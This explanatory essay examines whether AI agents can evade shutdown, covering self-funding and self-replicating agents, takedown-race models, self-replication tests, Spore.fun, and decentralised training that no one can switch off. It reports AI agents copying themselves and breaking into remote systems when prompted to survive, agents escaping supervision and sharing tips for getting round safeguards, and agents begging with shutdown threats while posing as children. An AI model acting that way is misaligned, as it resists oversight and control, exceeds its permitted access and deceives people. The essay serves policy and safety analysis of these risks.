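But the agent needs its machine, network connection and money at the same time. Even if it may have several suppliers for each, a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another, so spare wallets do not help an agent that has no computer.

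A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an agent has six needs, and each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing to serve it. The agent survives if at least one supplier for each need agrees.

| Suppliers available | Chance that the agent survives |
|---|---|
| One for each need | Under 2 per cent |
| Two for each need | About 18 per cent |
| Ten for each need | Over 99 per cent |
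| Ten for five of the needs, one for the sixth | About 50 per cent |

If the agent has two suppliers for each need, no single refusal can stop it, so Hu and Rong are right that there is no single point of intervention. But the agent will probably fail if the authorities approach all the suppliers. In the last row, its survival depends almost entirely on one supplier, even though it has many alternatives for its other needs.

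In practice, suppliers under the same law may all refuse together, so their decisions are not independent. If the authorities cannot tell which machine the agent is using, its supplier may never receive a request. An agent can also save money before an exchange cuts it off, but it cannot store computing power.

An agent does not need all six of Hu and Rong's layers continuously. Training is over once someone has published the model, so closing the training cluster afterwards does not affect the copies. An agent also does not consume anonymity while running. Closing one layer can therefore stop an agent only if the agent needs that layer continuously and cannot find a substitute in time.

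### Fewer such agents, or none at all?

Qu and colleagues make a weaker and more defensible claim about self-sovereign agents, which pay for, move and maintain themselves without continuing human help. They argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", meaning that it can make such agents rarer but cannot guarantee that there will be none. Similarly, they argue that legal liability may reduce launches by people who obey the law without eliminating anonymous ones. As of April 2026 they thought that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, so "existence" here means that somebody could create one.

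Few laws would count as successful if a single violation meant failure. Every country that bans theft still has thieves, but we don't usually conclude that theft is ungovernable. For harms that accumulate, what matters most is how many harmful agents there are and how long they run. If 1,000 fraudulent agents each take $2,000 a day for 100 days, their victims lose $200 million. If controls reduce this to 50 agents that run for 20 days each at the same daily rate, the loss falls to $2 million, so the controls prevent 99 per cent of the damage even though some agents remain.

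The number of agents also affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. With 1,000 agents, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, and with 50 it is about 5 per cent. That is a large reduction, but a 5 per cent chance would still be unacceptable if the disaster were terrible enough.

Qu and colleagues warn against dismissing rare agents, because early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal and had lasting effects. They argue that a few agents could have a large impact if they are hard to shut down, can pay their own running costs and can copy themselves. If copies start up faster than the authorities can remove them, a few agents can become many even when new launches are rare, and governments can no longer limit how common the agents are without preventing them from existing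 at all. Otherwise, governments can still do a lot to keep them rare. Qu and colleagues suggest three measures that don't require finding an agent's creator: watching for unusual patterns in how software acquires computing power, making fully automated participation more costly, and checking for human users in sensitive settings.

### The facts that the argument depends on

How much of the case survives depends on several questions of fact:

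- Can an agent earn its running costs and move to a new machine without human help? If a person has to do either, there is still someone for the authorities to look for.
- How capable are the models that people can train and run without large data centres? If harmful uses require more than that, the owners of those centres retain much of their influence.
- Which of an agent's continuous needs have only a few suppliers, would those suppliers refuse together, and how quickly could the agent replace them?
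- How often can investigators connect a wallet or a rented machine to a named person?
- When states acted against earlier decentralised systems, how far did use of those systems fall, and did other developers stop building them?
- How much damage could a single surviving agent do before anyone contained it?

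## Can an AI agent keep running when nobody can switch it off?

An agent that runs on someone else's computer needs that computer to stay on and somebody to pay for it. A self-sovereign agent would avoid depending on any one computer or payer by earning its own money, renting its own machines and copying itself before anyone could shut it down. By late 2026, people had built agents that did part of this, and researchers had shown other parts in tests, but there was no good public evidence of a single agent doing all of it for long.

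### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It obtains enough money or computing power to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor. It can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down. It also changes its strategies or tools as conditions change. They divide the route to such an agent into four levels, each adding to the one before.

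| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Browse, write code and use services over many steps, with accounts and money that a human supplies | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Closing the one machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replicating | Rent further machines, send its keys and memory there and resume work | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
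| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own code and strategies, test the changes and undo bad ones | No single organisation's decision |

On this scale, a rich agent can be easier to stop than a poor one. A Level 2 agent with a million dollars can still stop running when a single hosting company closes its account, while a Level 3 agent with $500 and three copies in different places survives the loss of any one copy.

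None of the levels requires an agent to want its freedom. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent is not self-conscious and keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue, changing only its methods. An instruction to keep earning is enough to give the agent a reason to keep running, because it earns nothing if it stops.

### What a wallet adds

Companies that sell cryptocurrency wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions, because a wallet doesn't make the model cleverer (intelligence autonomy) or harder to shut down (execution autonomy).

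Programs can make automatic payments through ordinary banks as well as through blockchain wallets. The advantage of a blockchain is that the network processes an agent's transfers like anyone else's. This neutrality makes it harder to cut off the agent's money, but it doesn't protect the machine the agent runs on.

A smart contract is hard to shut down because many validators all run the same program, and its users pay the fees. A Level 3 agent survives a shutdown only if another copy is still running elsewhere, and it has to pay for every hour that copy runs.

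Someone could try to combine the two by having a contract query a language model. Allen and colleagues describe a "rogue" contract that pays a reward for a crime, such as vandalising the Washington Monument by attaching a giant red balloon to it. Before acting, the culprit registers the detail "red balloon" with the contract in a concealed form. Afterwards the culprit reveals it, and the contract must check whether news reports mention a red balloon. It can't access the news directly, so it sends the question to a language model through an oracle, a service that brings outside information to a blockchain.

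Even if nobody can delete such a contract, the people who run the oracle can refuse to answer it. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles show the model the contract's code as well as the question, because a question about a red balloon looks harmless on its own. Criminals could set up an oracle without such checks, but they would then have to keep that service running too.

### Can an agent pay its way?

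To reach Level 2, an agent has to satisfy a break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write in essence as:

E(R) ≥ C

Here E(R) is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its operating cost over the same period. C has five parts: running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries.

Their paper includes two figures that give a rough idea of an agent's income and running costs. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At those rates, an agent running for all 168 hours of a week would spend about $168 and have about $32 left.

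But the two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that an agent running on M2.5 could earn the blog's income. M2.5 is only a model, so its hourly price probably covers just the first of the five costs. Tools, servers, fees and retries would have to come out of the remaining $32, which is less than $5 a day. The calculation also leaves out the developer's own work. The blog earned about ten cents a post, so a platform could end the income at once if it stopped paying for mass-produced writing.

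An agent can run out of money even if its average revenue covers its costs. Suppose it must pay $168 at the start of each week and begins with exactly that amount. Each week it has an equal chance of earning $400 or nothing, so its expected revenue is $200, which is more than it spends. It still has a 50 per cent chance of failing after one week, because if it earns nothing in the first week it can't pay for the second. An agent therefore needs savings as well as profitable work.

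Evidence about what agents can earn from ordinary work is mixed. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted freelance projects such as architectural design and game development. They use it first as an example of agents doing paid work and later as evidence that agents usually fail at it, since the reported success rate was 2.5 per cent. At that rate an agent pays for 40 attempts for each project it completes, so if each attempt costs $5, each success costs $200. Models have changed since 2025, so the 2.5 per cent rate doesn't show what a current agent could earn, but any estimate still needs to include the cost of failed attempts.

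Long jobs are difficult because agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its errors has a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. It is also risky for an agent to change its own methods, because a change that solves a new problem may break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues also point out that tests rarely measure revenue and cost together, so an agent can score well on tasks that would lose it money.

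One reply to sceptics is that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything to support itself. It could survive on one profitable niche, or work only when prices are favourable. The work doesn't have to be legal either. An agent seeking better returns might turn to spam or phishing because they pay more than legal work, even if its developer never intended that. Low earnings from freelance projects are therefore weak evidence that agents can't support themselves.

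Spending the money is easier than earning it. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) point to Venice.ai, which sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can already buy its own computation. But few developers have built agents that both earn and spend. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of blockchain agents, places agents that sustain themselves on blockchain revenue in one of the emptiest parts of its classification. Dozens of trading agents are in use, but they mostly trade within limits that someone else has set.

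### Can copies start faster than anyone removes them?

At Level 3 the agent's survival depends on a race. Qu and colleagues say that persistence becomes practical when:

s > t

Here s is the rate at which the agent brings working copies online, and t is the rate at which others take them down (the paper uses lambda for both).

A small difference in how fast defenders take down copies can determine whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose, using invented rates, that each copy starts 0.20 new copies a day, or one every five days on average. If defenders take down copies at a rate of 0.25 per copy per day, the population shrinks by about 5 per cent a day and halves in about 14 days. If the takedown rate is only 0.15, the population grows by about 5 per cent a day and doubles in about 14 days.

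Growth on average doesn't mean that any particular launch succeeds. Take the growing case, start with one copy, and let q be the probability that its whole line eventually dies out. The first event is either a takedown, with probability 0.15/0.35 = 3/7, or a new copy, with probability 0.20/0.35 = 4/7. After a new copy starts there are two, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability q² if their fates are independent. So:

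q = 3/7 + (4/7)q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.75, and the smaller one applies to a growing population. Three launches in four fail, even though copies on average multiply faster than defenders remove them. Starting with ten copies cuts the chance of failure to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. If ten unconnected people each launch one copy, there is the same 94 per cent chance that at least one of them starts a line that lasts. A series of failed experiments is thus poor evidence that the next one will fail.

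Even when the number of copies is shrinking, defenders may need months to remove them. At the rates used for that case, 1,000 copies take about 138 days to fall to one on average, and the remaining copies can do harm during that time.

Real copies would not be independent. If they all buy computation from the same seller, that seller can stop them all by refusing service, and a flaw in their shared harness may let defenders find them all. But investigators can close only so many accounts in a day, so the takedown rate per copy may fall as the number of copies grows.

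The race also depends on the agent's income, because a new copy costs money. Suppose an agent earns the $32 weekly surplus from the earlier example and gives each new copy $168, enough to run for one week. Saving that much takes 37 days, so copies would have to survive about 37 days on average to keep the population steady. Each copy would need a surplus of about $235 a week to start 0.20 copies a day, so it would have to earn roughly twice what the blog did.

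An agent can escape this limit if it breaks into computers instead of renting them, or if a human pays for the copies, though investigators may be able to trace that person's payments. Qu and colleagues expect developers who want a profit to keep a financial connection to their agents at first. Agents might share a wallet with their developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Or they might pay the developer a share of their surplus. Only copies with entirely separate wallets would have no financial connection to the developer, and they would bring the developer no income.

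### Have models copied themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early set of tests for self-replication, in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks covered getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That fell to nine families on the hardest version of the tasks. Models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

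Allowing ten attempts makes the test generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. The low success rate per attempt gives a defender little reassurance if an agent can keep trying, but it matters a great deal if the first failure exposes the agent. Succeeding at separate tasks is also easier than completing the whole chain, where one failure can end the attempt.

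Later work tested whether models could copy themselves from start to finish. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes experiments by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. In one study, Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 of them copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". The 11 included some fairly limited models with about 14 billion parameters. In several experiments, models given a little prompting broke into remote computer systems and copied themselves there to get more resources, without further human help.

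A small model is easier to move and needs less hardware at its destination. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes, and compression can make it much smaller. If the weights are open, the agent doesn't have to steal them. An agent that uses a closed model can copy its harness and memory, but the copies still depend on the model's owner for every step.

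Pan's models acted on prompts that encouraged them to survive, so the results are weak evidence that models would try to escape unprompted, though anyone who wants to launch a self-copying agent can supply the prompt. A bigger limitation is that making one copy doesn't show that a population of copies could keep running. An experiment that ends when the copy starts does not measure how quickly defenders would find it, whether it could earn enough to cover its running costs, or how often it could copy itself again onto computers whose owners were looking for it.

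### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal is the most famous agent with money of its own, and a person did much of its work. Andy Ayrey, a researcher, had conversations with an Anthropic model and made Truth Terminal by further training Meta's Llama 70b on them. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the agent about $50,000 in Bitcoin. Somebody then created a coin called GOAT, inspired by a joke religion that Truth Terminal had been promoting on X, and sent some to the agent's wallet. In October 2024 the coin's price reached $0.52, which made the agent's roughly 1.93 million coins worth a million dollars.

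Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages Truth Terminal answered. Many people tried to trick it into sending them money, but Lazar notes that this was pointless because Truth Terminal could act only through Ayrey. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, Ayrey describes choosing between branches of the model's output. He seems unsure whether the "agent" is the model, the bot or the ideas that spread from it.

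Later accounts credit Truth Terminal with doing more on its own. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that it ran its X account autonomously and issued the GOAT coin itself, but Lazar, writing at the time, says that an unidentified person created the coin. Going by Lazar's and Ayrey's descriptions, Truth Terminal was a Level 1 agent with a large fortune. Its success shows that an AI can attract money, but not that it can manage money or keep running without a human.

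Spore.fun was a more serious attempt at independence. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, the network of rented machines with enclaves, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued its own coin on the Solana blockchain, advertised it on X and was meant to pay for its enclave from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with small random changes to its settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the program shut the agent down and put its remaining money into a common fund.

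Hu and Rong followed the project through its posts, blockchain records and interviews with two developers. The original agent successfully copied itself, producing two agents named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its coin had a total market value of $1.1 million. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to run the agent for 13 years at $1 an hour if it could sell its holdings at the quoted price.

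People did much of the adapting that a Level 4 agent would need to do. When automated traders known as snipers bought the agents' new coins the moment they appeared and drove away ordinary buyers, the developers rewrote the launch procedure to protect later generations. Outsiders could change the agents without opening the enclaves. Hostile users found that an insult repeated often enough entered an agent's memory, and the agent began to repeat it. The developers also could not fully predict how the agents would behave. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after separate experiences on X, Adam's posts rejected human involvement in its offspring while Eve's welcomed it.

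Several parties could still stop or cripple a Spore.fun agent. The developers had a kill switch. X limited how often accounts could post, required a verified phone number for those using its developer tools, and introduced a rule in April 2025 allowing it to suspend bots it considered manipulative. Most of all, the agents needed speculators to keep buying their coins, and the speculators could stop at any time. Their money came from outside what Phala describes as a "closed-loop economy".

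Most of these agents have stopped. On 27 November 2026 CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, valued all the original agent's coins at about $62,000, an eighth of the sum an agent once needed to reproduce. The coin's price was 99.9 per cent below its January 2025 peak, and seven cents' worth had been traded in the previous day. According to Solana Compass, a guide to Solana projects, the agent has not posted on X since January 2026.

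The program may still be running in its enclave. X may have blocked its account, or the program may have stopped posting. An undated directory entry, The Grid's *Spore*, still lists the project as active, though such labels easily go out of date. A new signed statement from the enclave would be better evidence. Without one, it is reasonable to conclude that the Spore.fun experiment has ended as a self-supporting population, but it remains uncertain whether the first agent is still running. Its coin is still on the blockchain, but the coin can exist without the agent.

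### Agents out of bounds in 2026

The most alarming reports of 2026 concerned agents belonging to OpenAI, which controls its own models. Two reports on 26 August disclosed an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. *OpenAI 内部，AI 建立了三代「文明」* ("Inside OpenAI, AI built three generations of 'civilisation'") (Wildcard, 2026) compared the news to films about AI that nobody can control. In early September, *OpenAI Denies Coverup After Rogue Swarm of Agents* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a second site, an obscure German wiki that the agents had reportedly turned into a forum for sharing tips on getting round safeguards. OpenAI denied covering this up.

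Agents that use an outside website in this way have escaped their developer's supervision, but the developer may still be able to switch them off. An agent that relies on a closed model for each step stops when the company stops answering its requests, unless it has copied the weights or moved to another model. The fear that comes from films is of agents that have done one of these things, but the reported use of the wiki does not establish that these agents had.

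Advice on the public wiki stays there after the agents that wrote it have stopped, and later agents may find it. One group of agents can therefore influence the next without copying any model weights, and shutting down every running agent would not undo that influence. Someone would also have to clean up the page, and perhaps check whether any of its text had reached the data used to train new models.

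*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that other agents were bombarding people with requests for $20, saying they would be shut down if they didn't get it, and sometimes pretending to be children. If a model costs $1 an hour to run, nine gifts of $20 a week would keep it running continuously. Begging could therefore sustain an agent that is bad at paid work. But the threat of shutdown is poor evidence about who pays the agent's bills, because a human fraudster could have an ordinary agent send the same plea and keep the money.

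### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent can also become ownerless by accident. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine an owner who dies, loses the private key, or belongs to an online organisation whose members lose interest. The blockchain doesn't record the change, and the agent keeps trading. Nobody is left to notice if its behaviour drifts, and behaviour that makes money is the most likely to persist. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feralized", like domestic animals that have gone wild.

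Some writers argue that an agent on a blockchain stops only when its money runs out, and that anyone can restart it by adding money to its wallet, even decades later. That is plausible for a smart contract, whose code stays on the ledger for as long as validators maintain it. But an agent built around a language model also needs its harness and memory, which are usually stored on a rented disk, and the disk's owner can erase them when the rent stops. If the only copy of the agent's key was in an enclave on a machine that has since been scrapped, any new money sent to the wallet would be stuck there.

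Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. Thieves could take over an agent by bribing witnesses to declare its living owner dead. A capable agent could invent a human owner, hire people to pass the identity checks, and so inherit itself. Stricter checks would help, but they would also make a convincing false identity more valuable. Hu and Fangting present all this as speculation and describe no actual case, though they start from the ordinary fact that people die and lose passwords.

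Some people may want an agent to outlive them. Hu and Long built a website where visitors draft instructions for an agent that would act after their death, then simulate its behaviour. The site does not activate the agents. One participant wanted theirs to keep improving their social media photographs forever. In the design, an agent would spend no more than the yield on the money its owner left it, so that the fund would last.

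An agent that costs $1 an hour to run costs $8,760 a year. An endowment of $219,000 yielding 4 per cent a year would cover that indefinitely, assuming no other expenses or price rises. The agent would meet the break-even condition without doing paid work, so the difficulty of earning money limits only agents that start with little. A wealthy sponsor could provide the endowment while alive or through a bequest.

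## Can powerful models be trained and run without large data centres?

An agent with enough money to run for decades still needs a model, which somebody has to train. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips in purpose-built data centres, which are easy to see and hard to move. If scattered machines could do the same work, governments could no longer keep track of powerful AI by watching a few large sites. So far they can't, and the largest published training run over the internet used less than a hundredth of the compute (total arithmetic operations) used to train GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. Running a finished model is much easier, though, and companies have published strong ones that can run on a single server.

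### Why training normally needs fast links

To train a language model, chips read a batch of text, predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and calculate how to change every weight to make the next predictions slightly better. These proposed changes make up the gradient, which has one number for each weight. To speed up training, developers give each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and divide the batch among them. After every step, the groups average their gradients and apply the same change, so their copies stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips send each other updates several times a second.

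A gradient is as big as the model, so it is slow to send. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update would take about 8 days. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so at that speed the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

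Data centres use special cables to move data quickly within and between servers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens between servers. The home connection in Epoch AI's example carries less than 0.01 gigabytes per second.

Ordinary training also needs reliable machines, because each group of machines waits for its slowest member. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the broken part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Volunteers' machines may drop out every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would hardly advance.

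### Many local steps, then a short exchange

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the copies don't have to stay identical all the time. They let eight groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. The final model was as good as one from ordinary training, and training it took 500 times less communication.

Covenant-72B, the model that about twenty participants at a time trained through the Bittensor network, used a descendant of this method. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a round that works roughly as follows:

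1. Every participant starts with the same weights and a different portion of the training text.
2. Each trains its own copy for 20 minutes, which is enough for 30 steps. The copies drift apart.
3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference sums up what its copy learned.
4. Each compresses this difference by dividing it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeping only the 64 largest in each block and rounding those to 2 bits. It saves what it left out and adds it to the next round's difference, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through.
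5. Everyone uploads the result to online storage. A program called a validator tests a sample of the uploads, mainly by checking whether they improve the model's predictions, and selects up to 20.
6. Everyone downloads the selected differences, averages them and applies the average to the weights from step 1. All the copies are then identical again.

Everything after the 20 minutes of training takes 70 seconds on average, so the chips spend about 94.5 per cent of their time training.

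Each number that a participant keeps takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. This compression shrinks a block from 131,072 bits (4,096 numbers of 32 bits) to 896, a factor of 146. For the whole model, it reduces each upload from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Participants also exchange data only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than if they shared full gradients at every step.

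Training this way wastes some computation because copies of the model that have drifted apart do not average perfectly. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the same pattern held for 10,000 groups, training would take about six times as much compute as in a data centre to reach the same quality.

Unreliable machines are also becoming less of an obstacle. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips no longer wait for each other, so training continues through repeated hardware failures. A central program still combines the groups' updates.

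### What people have trained over the internet

The training of INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter model, was only partly decentralised, despite its reputation. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, a finished model by Alibaba, and improved it through reinforcement learning. The model attempted maths and coding problems, a program checked the answers, and the developers adjusted the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Contributors' machines generated the attempts without needing to communicate with each other, but only a trusted central cluster changed the weights. Sending each new version to the contributors took about 14 minutes.

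In the INTELLECT-2 run, contributors did about four and a half times as much computing as the central cluster, but the gains were small. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Later tests by other researchers suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from. The run is good evidence that outsiders can supply most of the computing for this kind of further training, but not that they can build a strong model from scratch.

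Covenant-72B was trained from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a gaming computer would not have been enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the price of even the older H100 at $25,000.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and did somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from July 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model that was more than two and a half years old. It also used over half as much compute as Llama 2, even though the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling by about two thirds a year. The training data and other choices differed too, so training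 over the internet may not be the reason Covenant-72B needed this much compute.

A 2026 run allows a cleaner comparison with training in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. They split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so that machines with consumer graphics cards could contribute. The run used 330 machines, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model was almost as good as one from a reference run in a data centre, and the training was 63 per cent as efficient. The method therefore works on ordinary hardware, at least for a small model. The run still relied on some central control, because a single program admitted the machines and Pluralis's own services saved the model's progress.

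### How far behind is this?

Researchers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from it. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N includes only the parameters used.

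| Model | Where it was trained | Compute | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.05 times |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned) | One cluster | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Company cluster | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Company cluster | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 79 times |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | Company data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 138 times |

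GPT-5, released in August 2025, was not the largest training run of its time. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised ones. The compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the models of late 2026 are probably even further ahead of Covenant-72B.

Marin shows that open projects do not necessarily need decentralised computing. Its developers publish their code, data and failed experiments during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that a foundation had donated the computing power. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) ("Stanford launches the Marin project, training a 535-billion-parameter model in public"), the plan was to use 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips for about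 three months. Those 792 chips, in one cluster, would do more than five times as much computing as Covenant's whole network did.

Decentralised runs have been growing faster than frontier ones, by about 20 times a year since 2020. If both trends continued, Epoch AI calculates, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. But it doubts that the networks can attract enough chips, and looks at two precedents to see how large they might become:

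- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is close to GPT-4.
- Bitcoin pays its participants, and their equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier run in 2025.

Epoch AI concludes from these that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It regards slow connections as the lesser problem.

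*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) draws a more optimistic lesson from Bitcoin by measuring electricity instead of money. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100 chips draw at full power. This shows how much equipment people will connect if a network pays them. But mining machines cannot train AI, and people who own AI chips can already rent them to companies. A network would have to outbid those companies even though it would use the chips less efficiently.

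Hardware costs also rise faster than compute when training is spread over many small sites. In Rahman's simulation, a hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, raises the cost more than two-thousandfold. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, and averaging the results from thousands of sites wastes much of their work. The exact figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

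### What it means for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips it needs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that debates about it often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. Szeląg and colleagues draw the same distinction for systems in general. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a distributed run across a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. A government could order the company that owns those sites to stop, but no single company owns the sites in a decentralised run.

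Compute governance assumes that the authorities can detect a large training run and that somebody can halt it once they have found it. Decentralised training weakens both assumptions. The largest runs need over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, but a small site in a network doesn't stand out. Someone could also divide a run between several cloud companies, none of which would see its full size.

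Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but training still needs at least as many of them. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that comes from decentralised networks. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect those companies to stay ahead, and think export controls on chips will remain relevant. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could reduce the concentration of power and let people contribute private data without handing it over to an AI company.

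Decentralised networks could be dangerous even if they stay behind the frontier, because some dangers depend on what a model can do, however it compares with others. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold a year, one would exceed that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B, even while frontier models remained far ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, within a decade, regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically if these methods keep scaling. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which covers a shorter period.

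### The No-Off Problem

Long, who works at Pluralis, supports decentralised training but has also identified what may be its worst risk. He proposes that each participant hold only part of a model and earn a share of its ownership by contributing computing power. No participant could extract the whole model, so anyone who wanted to use it would have to go through the network.

No one acting alone could switch off such a model, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold all its parts. To stop it, participants would have to leave at about the same time and give up their income, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. The more capable the model, the more money participants would lose by leaving.

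Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it in large numbers and contributing bad updates until the model was ruined. This would be expensive, and good checks on contributions would defeat it. It also wouldn't work after training, when nobody is updating the weights. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting the network's communications.

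But splitting up a model makes it fragile. Suppose a finished model has seven parts and the authorities remove 90 per cent of the machines at random. If ten machines hold each part, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is only 5 per cent. With 47 machines per part, the chance is 95 per cent. A model that nobody can extract has no complete backup elsewhere, so losing every copy of one part would destroy the model.

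Long argues that this approach would, on balance, make advanced AI safer because the public could inspect how the model was trained, no single company would control it, and nobody could take a private copy and remove its safeguards. The last benefit requires a reliable way to prevent extraction, which his 2024 paper left for later work. The No-Off Problem is also still mostly a future risk. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training protocol, and whoever controlled Pluralis-8B's gatekeeper program could have refused new machines.

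### What it takes to run a model

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The machine has to store the weights, but not the gradient or the other records that training needs. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often compress weights from 16 bits to 4, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, 72 billion parameters take up 36 gigabytes and a trillion take up 500.

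| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A home computer with 24 GB of memory |
| 72 billion | 36 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip, or two 24 GB gaming cards |
| 535 billion | 268 GB | Four 80 GB chips |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |

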